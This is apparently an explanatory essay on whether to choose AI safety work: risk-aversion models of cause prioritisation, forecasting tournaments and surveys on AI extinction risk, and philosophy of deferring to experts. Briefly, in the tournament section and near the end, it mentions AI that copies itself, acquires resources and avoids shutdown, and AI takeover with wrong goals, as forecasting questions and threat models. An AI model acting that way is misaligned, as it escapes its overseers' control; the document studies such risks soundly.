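In 2023 Rethink Priorities tested how several attitudes to risk affect the choice between causes. It compared malaria nets, road safety laws, campaigns to free hens from cages, two ways of improving the lives of farmed shrimp, and hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The "risky" projects are less likely than the "cautious" ones to have any effect and more likely to backfire, but they do more good if they succeed. Since nobody knows how long the benefits would last, the study gives results for 100 to 1,000 years and for 10,000 to 100,000 years.

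The table shows the scores, as corrected in November 2023, converted into approximate healthy years of human life per $1,000 and adjusted for each attitude. Negative numbers mean a project is worse than doing nothing. The ambiguity columns use the stronger of two levels of aversion to unknown probabilities.

| Project | Expected value | Difference-making risk aversion | Ambiguity aversion | Risk aversion about outcomes | Risk aversion about outcomes plus ambiguity aversion |
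|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, 10,000 years or more | 100,000 | −200,000 | −130,000 | 20,000 | −16,000 |
| Cautious, 10,000 years or more | 40,000 | −6,300 | 25,000 | 7,900 | 4,000 |
| Risky, up to 1,000 years | 1,600 | −2,000 | −1,300 | 200 | −160 |
| Cautious, up to 1,000 years | 630 | −60 | 320 | 80 | 40 |
| Hen campaigns | 1,300 | 630 | 630 | 1,300 | 630 |
| Malaria nets | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 16 |

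A donor who maximises expected value, or who is risk-averse about outcomes, would put the risky long-lasting project first. If she is also ambiguity-averse, she would put the cautious one first, while difference-making risk aversion would lead her to favour helping hens. The hen option ranks well partly because Rethink Priorities estimates that hens have about a 90 per cent chance of being able to feel and, if they can, a capacity for welfare that averages 0.29 of a human's. A donor who gives animals little or no weight can ignore that row, and would then prefer the cautious existential risk projects to malaria nets under every attitude except difference-making risk aversion.

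A second study counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, which is closer to the woman's position. Rethink Priorities modelled twelve projects costing $100 million each. One would cut existential risk by an average of 0.003 percentage points per $1 billion spent, the same rate as removing a hundredth of a 3 per cent risk for $10 billion. It gains about 47 healthy years per $1,000, compared with 19 for malaria nets. But it has only a 20 per cent chance of having any effect, and if it does, a 45 per cent chance of making things worse. With moderate risk aversion about outcomes, its score falls to about 5, while malaria nets stay at about 20.

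This is the opposite of what the insurance analogy suggests. According to the study's summary, fear of bad outcomes makes existential risk projects more valuable relative to other causes, but the results don't show this when the comparison is with malaria nets. The bad outcomes ranked in this model also include immense suffering among hens and shrimp, so fearing the worst isn't quite the same as fearing extinction. The inputs are also largely guesses, so these results are weak evidence against the simpler calculation, in which risk aversion favours safety work.

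Rethink Priorities has since built a larger model that also covers uncertainty about AI, disagreements between ethical views and the value of giving more money to particular charitable funds. It uses the model to recommend how donors should divide money between causes. It also offers an online quiz, the Donor Compass, which suggests a division based on the donor's own assumptions, including her attitude to risk.

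### When the odds are unknown

Because estimates of AI risk differ widely, ambiguity aversion, the dislike of uncertain probabilities, could matter more here than the dislike of known risks. In the studies by Rethink Priorities, it most reduces the scores of projects that might backfire. Two of the twelve projects have nearly the same expected value, about 190 and 200 healthy years per $1,000, but the first has a 9 per cent chance of increasing the risk and the second about 40 per cent. Under risk aversion about outcomes alone, both score about 25. Strong ambiguity aversion lowers the first to about 16, level with malaria nets, and the second to about 6.

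Ambiguity about the probability of the catastrophe can have the opposite effect. Suppose the woman thinks any credence between 1 and 10 per cent is reasonable, and plans for the worst by using 10 per cent. If $10 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, safety work saves living people much more cheaply than malaria prevention. But if she is also pessimistic about the work and assumes the money removes only a thousandth of the risk, malaria prevention is cheaper. Which cause planning for the worst favours therefore depends on which unknowns she is pessimistic about.

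She may not have to choose one cause. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* argues that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can each be a good reason to divide donations among several charities instead of giving everything to the most promising one. Money is easier to divide this way than a career.

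## A forecasting tournament: what the experts say and how far it can be tested

The woman's 3 per cent credence equals the median estimate of the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to change one another's minds. Eighty were experts, including 32 on AI. The other 89 were *superforecasters*, people who had predicted events such as foreign elections unusually well in earlier contests.

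In the tournament, extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing this by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among AI experts.

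A gap this large matters to the woman. If her credence fell from 3 to 0.38 per cent, her break-even chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen would rise from 1 in 1.35 million to about 1 in 170,000.

### Four months of argument

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next, the institute merged the teams and had the two groups debate each other. Finally, each team read what other teams had written. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described this process in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

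The institute set aside money to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. Few people would be motivated by a prize in 2100, so on the long-range questions participants could earn money by predicting the answers of other experts and superforecasters. A separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public gives this method, called *reciprocal scoring*, some support. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers to short-range questions were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such reward. Teammates in the tournament also voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash. However, the published medians come from a simpler question, which asked participants what they themselves believed.

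The AI experts began at 6 per cent and ended at 3, while the superforecasters went from 0.5 to 0.38. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger gives the change little weight, since news during those months could have caused it. Some of the debate made little progress. When one expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster answered that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

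Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody would check their forecasts about 2100 and embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were.

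Some participants thought the debate was too thin. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought that 59 questions spread people's attention too widely. A sceptical participant replying there complained that most of the worried people understood machine learning only superficially. Another said only about a third of his group joined the discussion. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

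### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and only one subject, AI. It chose them because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Both groups read, wrote and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

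The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. By then each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining disagreement.

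The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Learning the answer to even a question this good would, on average, close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

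The sceptics and the worried group agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI will cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They differed mainly on timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

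That difference matters to someone at the start of a forty-year career. If the sceptics are right, most of the danger will come long after she retires, and later researchers will be able to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. So she could accept their 30 per cent estimate and still have little reason to start now.

The two sides also started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Eight more weeks of discussion probably wouldn't settle which precedent fits AI better.

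### Checking the forecasts that have come due

By 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred on this question and three standard tests of AI ability, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

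The experts may simply expect more of new technology in general, which would make this a weaker reason to trust them about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also covers green technology, where both groups expected too much and the experts' error was larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50.

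Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. As individuals, neither group did better than a simple forecast that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, which is some reason to look at group medians instead of picking a favourite forecaster.

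Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-range risks, including extinction. So the results don't support 0.38 per cent over 3 per cent, or the reverse, even though one group predicted AI progress more accurately.

Part of the reason is that someone can underestimate AI's abilities without being wrong about its dangers. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Faster progress should therefore make a typical superforecaster more worried, but most of the disagreement would remain. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates.

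The long-range forecasts are nearly impossible to check. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI-caused extinction, a forecaster who put the risk at 0.38 per cent will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62 per cent, and one who put it at 3 per cent will have given it 97 per cent. The first probability is only about 1.03 times the second, so seventy-eight years of survival would be very weak evidence for the lower estimate.

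Reciprocal scores, which measure how well forecasters predict other people's answers, are weak evidence of how well they can predict what will happen in 2100. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters had a median of 0.088 per cent for AI-caused extinction, and the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts had 0.24 per cent, but that group of experts had only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this scoring also came from predicting one another. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity with each other's views.

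### From 0.38 per cent to 25 per cent

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. It contacted 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues and received 2,052 replies (10 per cent). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, the median estimated probability of extinction or a comparably severe loss of human power was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The median had been 5 per cent a year earlier.

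People who work on these risks give higher figures still. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees a similar question. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median answer was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
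|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any date | 10% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

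These figures measure different things. *Disempowerment* means that humans survive but lose control of their future. The tournament's question left this out, though some people consider it most of the danger. One summit attendee put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad. The summit's question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover the risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases. The question for AI researchers had no deadline, which matters a great deal if much of the risk comes after 2100.

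The woman's calculation counts 8 billion deaths, so only the tournament's figures fit it directly. If she uses 25 per cent instead, she has to decide how bad it would be if everyone lived but nobody was in charge, and then subtract the part that has nothing to do with AI.

### Who answers, and how they hear the question

People who think the risk is negligible rarely attend a summit on existential security. The lowest answer from any of the 59 was 5 per cent, thirteen times the superforecasters' median. A critic also complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and had given them essays from that outlook to read.

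Such selection can have a large effect on estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who chose to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard, using nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers. Small changes in the wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but most of it is probably due to the kind of people who chose to attend.

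The survey of researchers could have the same problem, since only 10 per cent responded. If the nine in ten who didn't reply would have averaged 5 per cent, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent instead of 18. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew on.

Selection also affected the tournament, in more than one direction. About 42 per cent of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong, so a fuller sample of superforecasters might have given an even lower median. Forecasters on the site Metaculus are more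 worried than the superforecasters. Their mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points of it from AI, according to Growiec and Prettner.

A representative sample of experts wouldn't necessarily be well informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the basic ideas of AI safety. People who know those ideas often learned them because they were already worried, so it is hard to find a group that is both well informed and not selected for its opinion.

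Wording can matter as much as selection. AI Impacts asks about the same topic in several ways because, according to its *FAQ*, answers turned out to depend on apparently unimportant choices. In its latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view on either question.

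The institute found a far larger effect when it asked several hundred members of the public the tournament's questions. Their median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The institute then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. At that level, removing the whole risk would save an expected 267 of the 8 billion people now alive, not many more than the 178 the woman can save through malaria prevention.

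The second answer isn't obviously better than the first. When the institute removed the rarest events from its list, several people chose the lowest odds still on it, so they may only have meant "very unlikely". As of the 2024 interview, nobody had tried the list on the experts or superforecasters. They are more used to working with probabilities, so their answers would probably change less, but even a tenfold drop would matter to the woman.

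Answers in words avoid these problems because they give no number. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it is that a self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 per cent called it very plausible and 8 per cent not at all plausible, as Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. But someone who thinks a major risk very plausible could put the chance of disaster at 2 per cent or at 40 per cent.

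Even a clear question can lead to a misleading number. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would eventually say that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

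### Acting on numbers this weak

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of AI-caused extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to AI-caused extinction to support such an estimate. There is also no theory for calculating the risk, as there is for calculating an asteroid's path. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement. They also argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would be worth adopting even if the risk were negligible.

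Forecasting researchers accept much of the criticism. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that could stand in for the distant ones. Karger also says that the truth needn't lie between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. He defends the numbers by arguing that people who make decisions about AI already rely on forecasts, usually unstated ones, and that a stated forecast is easier to challenge.

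That defence applies even more to someone choosing a career, since she can't put off the choice until the evidence improves. If she decides that all the estimates are worthless and stays in her profession, she is still acting as if safety work does less good than her donations. The objection about freedom doesn't apply to her. Government restrictions on AI burden people who think the danger is imaginary, but she can change jobs without anyone's agreement. None of this makes the 3 per cent estimate more reliable, and she may do better to use a range.

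She could also ask whether her decision depends on the size of the risk. Although the tournament's two groups disagreed widely about the size, both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among catastrophic risks. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction by AI was five times their estimate for extinction by nuclear war. But the options didn't include causes like malaria, so the answers help someone who has already decided to work on catastrophic risks much more than someone who is still deciding.

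Karger suggests running a calculation with both the experts' and the superforecasters' figures to see whether the result changes. In the comparison with malaria prevention, the two figures lead to different results only if $10 billion of safety spending removes between about 1 and 7 per cent of the risk. If it removes 1 per cent, for example, saving a living person through AI safety costs slightly less than through malaria prevention on the experts' figure, but about $32,900 on the superforecasters'. In that range, someone who is only partly convinced of the risk has to decide how much weight to give each group and her own judgement.

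## An outsider tries to form her own view: how much to trust experts

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a Finnish data scientist with a master's degree focused on machine learning, tried for years to decide what she thought about AI risk. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), she describes hearing about it from friends in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The first two people to raise it with her had studied philosophy, and she spent an hour over lunch explaining to one of them how machine learning works. Her professors had taught her that the real dangers were biased data, surveillance, military use and lost jobs.

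At first Hyvärinen avoided forming a view on AI risk. She gave up on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, said she didn't know enough to have an opinion, and then decided she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem. She also noticed that she found a pandemic from a laboratory leak more plausible than dangerous AI, although she was no biologist, and she worried that she seemed to believe only in catastrophes she didn't understand. Meanwhile, at least one of her friends had begun to take AI risk less seriously because Hyvärinen knew the technology and seemed unconvinced.

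In 2021 she decided to read until she understood why others were worried. She finished *Superintelligence*, which made her less worried, partly because it discusses copying the values of AIs that aliens might have built in other universes. She found Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* far more credible, but the danger still seemed remote from any method she knew. She then took a course on AI safety and looked for participants who had worked in machine learning before they became concerned. She found three, and all of them said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

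She also tried to separate the arguments from the social pressure. After each course meeting she felt relieved that nobody had found her out. She realised that she had been playing a role, using the field's vocabulary and speaking of AI safety as something "we" should work on, and that what she learned in that role didn't affect her real opinions. If the risk was serious, almost everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, but if it wasn't, she thought she might have to leave a movement she loved. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she stopped looking into the risk and treated it as unimportant. After a few hours of discussion they said yes, at least as long as she didn't start working against AI safety.

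Hyvärinen never reached a settled view, and her forum profile describes her as "confused about AI safety". But when a reader asked for numbers, she gave some about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

| Step | Hyvärinen | The reader |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI within 100 years | 1% | 50% |
| AGI leads to superintelligence | 99% | 70% |
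| Superintelligence destroys humanity | 80% | 40% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14% |

Hyvärinen thought that less general systems might be dangerous too, so 0.8 per cent isn't her estimate of the whole risk. Still, the table shows where she and the reader disagree. Hyvärinen is more worried than the reader about what would happen after AGI, and if she accepted the reader's 50 per cent chance of AGI this century, her total would rise to 40 per cent. The reader therefore needs to know who can best judge whether AGI is coming this century, not whom to trust about AI risk in general. Both groups in the forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress after 2022, which counts against Hyvärinen's 1 per cent chance of AGI this century but isn't evidence about her 80 per cent figure for what would follow.

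### Judging experts without being one

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks whether someone who can't assess a subject herself can have good reason to believe one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people able to assess expertise think of them, including their formal credentials
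- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she can watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more. Quick, fluent answers are a weaker sign, because people can learn to give them without knowing the subject. Hyvärinen had little chance to watch such a debate. Her friends often answered her questions with a link, and when the link didn't help, some of them gave up on the discussion.

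Credentials didn't help her much either. A friend who researched algorithms read both books and decided that Russell was clearly not a madman, but he couldn't see why Russell was worried when the machine learning professor at their university wasn't, and he stayed out of the subject. Track records would be better evidence, but no expert has one for predictions about human extinction.

People paid to work on AI safety have a reason to think the danger is large, while people paid to build AI have a reason to think it is small, since otherwise they may be contributing to a catastrophe and may have to give up their work. A job can also shape someone's judgement without any financial motive. Hyvärinen had to estimate what current technology could do for clients and explain why AI wouldn't solve everything, so she learned to make cautious estimates. That is a good habit for planning next year's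 project, but it may lead her to underestimate what AI will do in fifty years. These biases may not be equally strong, so a novice can't assume that they cancel out.

### When agreement adds nothing

Counting heads looks easier than judging arguments, but Goldman shows that it can mislead. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, and yet someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. For two experts who both believe a claim, the strength of the evidence is

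**strength of the first opinion × (chance that the second expert agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that she agrees if it is false)**

Suppose an expert has an 80 per cent chance of believing a claim if it is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Her belief multiplies the odds by four, which raises a credence of 3 per cent to 11 per cent. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the odds multiply by four again and the credence rises to 33 per cent. If the second expert copies the first, the credence stays at 11 per cent. A follower who adopts the first expert's beliefs only 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims.

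Someone who learned a claim from an expert can still add evidence by agreeing with it, if she studied his reasons and might have caught a mistake. If she would accept the claim 90 per cent of the time when he is right and 60 per cent when he is wrong, her agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the credence from 11 to 16 per cent. The three practitioners who were persuaded by *Superintelligence* may have checked its reasons in this way. But Hyvärinen found them on a course about AI safety, where she was unlikely to meet practitioners who had read the book and dismissed it.

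People who already find the danger plausible are the most likely to join the field. Suppose 1,000 machine learning experts read the argument, and 50 find it convincing because it fits their intuitions, whether or not it is true. If those 50 go into AI safety, everyone in the field agrees that the risk is serious, but their agreement is no evidence that it is. It would be more informative to know what share of readers were convinced and why they differed from the rest. Most of Hyvärinen's friends told her they had started reading about AI because they had always thought it was important. One commenter, who had accepted the book's arguments right away, wondered whether this was because being smart had mattered so much to him as a child.

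*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) describes a similar pattern among philosophers. Most are atheists, but most who specialise in religion believe in God, probably in part because believers are more likely to choose the subject. So an outsider shouldn't simply side with the specialists, but she shouldn't ignore them either, since they know the arguments best.

### Meeting in the middle

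A novice still has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own, where a peer is roughly someone you think is as likely as you are to judge the matter correctly. Otherwise you could assume that your peer was wrong in most of your past disagreements, and conclude without any independent check that you are the better judge. Elga denies that this commits you to suspending judgement on everything your clever friends dispute.

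Equal weight is most convincing in simple cases. Kelly (2010) describes two people who watch the same race and disagree about which horse won, and says that both should suspend judgement until they have more evidence. Arguments about AI are different, because people can examine each other's reasons. The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that when he disagrees with an equally talented friend, he has already looked at her reasons and found them unconvincing, so he sees no reason to move halfway towards her conclusion. Philosophers who put the evidence first can add that whoever has read the evidence correctly would be moving towards a mistake. But reading the evidence correctly feels much the same as misreading it. Weatherson's objection doesn't help Hyvärinen much in any case. She had rejected some arguments in the books, but she couldn't work out what convinced her friends, so she could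 hardly have found their reasons unconvincing.

Lewis defends a strong form of deference, which he calls epistemic modesty. He argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one peer, and less than that of people who know more. Suppose Adam thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, his peer, puts the chance at 40 per cent. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 per cent, and over thousands of such disputes he would be more accurate than someone who always favoured Adam. Adam knows everything the outsider knows about how reliable he and Beatrice are, so he should say 60 per cent too. If he moves back towards 80 because of the shape of the leaves, he counts the leaves twice, since his first estimate already reflected them.

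By this standard, two books and a course should barely affect what Hyvärinen believes, and if the experts are divided, she shouldn't be confident of any answer. But she would still have to choose which experts to trust. Lewis gives the example of someone asking in the early 1940s whether explosives will become many orders of magnitude more powerful. Experts on explosives would have said no, and physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. For AI risk, one might ask machine learning researchers, forecasters or safety researchers. Lewis admits that choosing between such groups starts to look a lot like thinking about the question itself.

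Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty because it makes people ignore what they know about themselves. People who are dreaming often believe they are awake. If you judged your reliability only by how often people who think they are awake are right, he says, you should be about 67 per cent sure that you are awake now. He prefers to learn how far to trust particular people. He once spent two months writing a lesson that a colleague had advised him to improvise, and after the lesson failed, he became much more hesitant to disagree with her.

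Lewis can accept most of this, since he also gives better judges more weight. They disagree more about how often people can tell that they know better than the experts. Lewis thinks even unusually good contrarians are wrong more often than right. Hyvärinen seems to have no record of beating experts on questions like this one, and someone without such a record has little reason to hold out for 0.8 per cent.

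Modesty may also undermine itself, because many philosophers reject it and a modest person should apparently defer to them. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Elga concludes that people should adjust their views on many subjects when others disagree, but not their views on how to handle disagreement. Lewis makes the same exception and admits it is inelegant.

### What deference does to a group

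Suppose Adam puts the probability at 80 per cent, and Beatrice moves from 40 to 60 after hearing his view. If she tells people only her new figure, she misleads Charlie, who independently thinks the probability is 40 per cent. He would average 80, 60 and 40 and get 60. The three original opinions average 53, so he has given Adam's too much weight. Lewis's solution is for people to keep two figures, one for how things look to them and one that takes everybody's views into account, and to tell others the first. Several commenters on Hyvärinen's essay said that they rely partly on the opinions of people they respect. If they pass on only the combined figure, anyone who surveys them will count the same few people's opinions many times.

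A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* reports simulations of people who guess a cow's weight in turn, each mixing her own observation with the average guess so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the average approaches the true weight. If each guess is 90 per cent the earlier average and 10 per cent the person's own observation, the first person's observation still makes up about two thirds of the average after 100 guesses. Without deference, it would make up 1 per cent. Lewis complains that effective altruists behave rather like this, deferring to a few "thought leaders" while thinking of themselves as independent.

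### Three estimates and two averages

Suppose the woman with 3 per cent credence decides to defer to the experts, and gives equal weight to estimates of 0.4, 5 and 25 per cent. These are close to figures from superforecasters, AI researchers and leaders in AI safety, though the three groups answered somewhat different questions. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent.

She could also average the odds. The three probabilities correspond to odds of about 0.0040, 0.0526 and 0.3333 to 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

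**∛(0.0040 × 0.0526 × 0.3333) = 0.041**

Odds of 0.041 to 1 are a probability of about 4 per cent, less than half the ordinary average.

The ordinary average makes sense if she thinks that exactly one of the three groups has the right probability, but she has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks all three are making imperfect judgements of the same evidence. The ordinary average depends mostly on the highest estimate, so it would be over 8 per cent even if the other two groups said zero. The geometric mean is very sensitive to estimates near zero. If the lowest estimate fell from 0.4 to 0.04 per cent, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 4 to 1.9 per cent.

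With the ordinary average, the result can also depend on whether people combine their opinions before or after they get new evidence, an awkward feature that Wilson's *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* examines. Suppose some news triples the odds of catastrophe. If the woman averages the groups' estimates and then updates on the news, she gets 25 per cent, but if each group updates before she averages, she gets 22 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 11 per cent in either order.

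No simple average works in every case. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, find that the most obvious ways of making equal weight precise conflict with standard probability theory. Lewis uses an example from Hal Finney to show one reason averaging can fail. Two coins have landed heads, and two people each see a different one. Each says there is a 50 per cent chance that both are heads, so any average of their answers is 50 per cent. But either would have said zero if she had seen tails, so once they hear each other's answers, both can be certain of two heads. Averaging misses this because each has evidence the other lacks.

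Whether the averaging rule matters to the woman depends on how effective safety work is. If $10 billion removes 1 per cent of the risk, her break-even credence is 2.8 per cent, and safety work looks better than malaria prevention on both averages. If it removes only 0.5 per cent, her break-even credence rises to 5.6 per cent. Saving a living person through safety work then costs about $2,500 on the ordinary average and $6,300 on the geometric mean, compared with $4,500 for malaria prevention. The choice of average then decides which cause looks better, even though she trusts the same people equally either way. The choice matters whenever $10 billion removes between roughly 0.27 and 0.7 per cent of the risk.

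Including her own 3 per cent as a fourth estimate would make much less difference. The ordinary average would fall to 8.4 per cent and the geometric mean to 3.7.

### Trusting experts about the danger and about the remedy

Someone who accepts other people's estimate of the risk still has to estimate how much her work would reduce it, and she may need to ask different people about that. Forecasters are experienced with probabilities but may know little about whether a research method will work. Safety researchers know the methods better, but they disagree about them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how AI might go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to this view than expected and found the field more divided than outsiders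 may assume.

Commenters on Hyvärinen's essay, for example, discussed Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* that AI should treat human preferences as something it doesn't fully know and has to learn from how people behave. One thought this did less than 5 per cent of the conceptual work needed to make AI safe, and probably less than 1 per cent. Another thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a known objection would defeat the approach, but that otherwise people should obviously pursue it. A newcomer who deferred to both of them would learn that the problem deserves attention, but not whether to spend her career on this approach.

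People rarely enter the field unless they already think the danger is serious, so their agreement about its size is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement about remedies is more informative, because they don't have to favour any particular remedy to get in. Where they disagree about remedies, an outsider should probably lower her estimate of how much any one approach will achieve. The woman could therefore raise her estimate of the risk from 3 to 5 per cent out of respect for the experts and still find safety work less attractive than before.

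### Working on a problem you don't believe in

In a related forum discussion, one commenter doubted that people who took up AI safety only because smart people disagreed with them would do really good research on the most important problems, and thought donating or engineering work would suit them better. Another said that many effective altruists who work on or take an interest in AI risk mention early on that a lot of smart people are worried. If so, people in the field already commonly rely on others' judgment.

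The doubt is reasonable, because a researcher has to decide which experiments to run and which results matter, and she has little to guide her if she can't explain how a catastrophe might happen. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen guesses that someone with no technical skill who understands AI safety well is worth more to the field than a skilled person who doesn't understand it at all. He thinks understanding matters more than ever because AI can now do much of the research.

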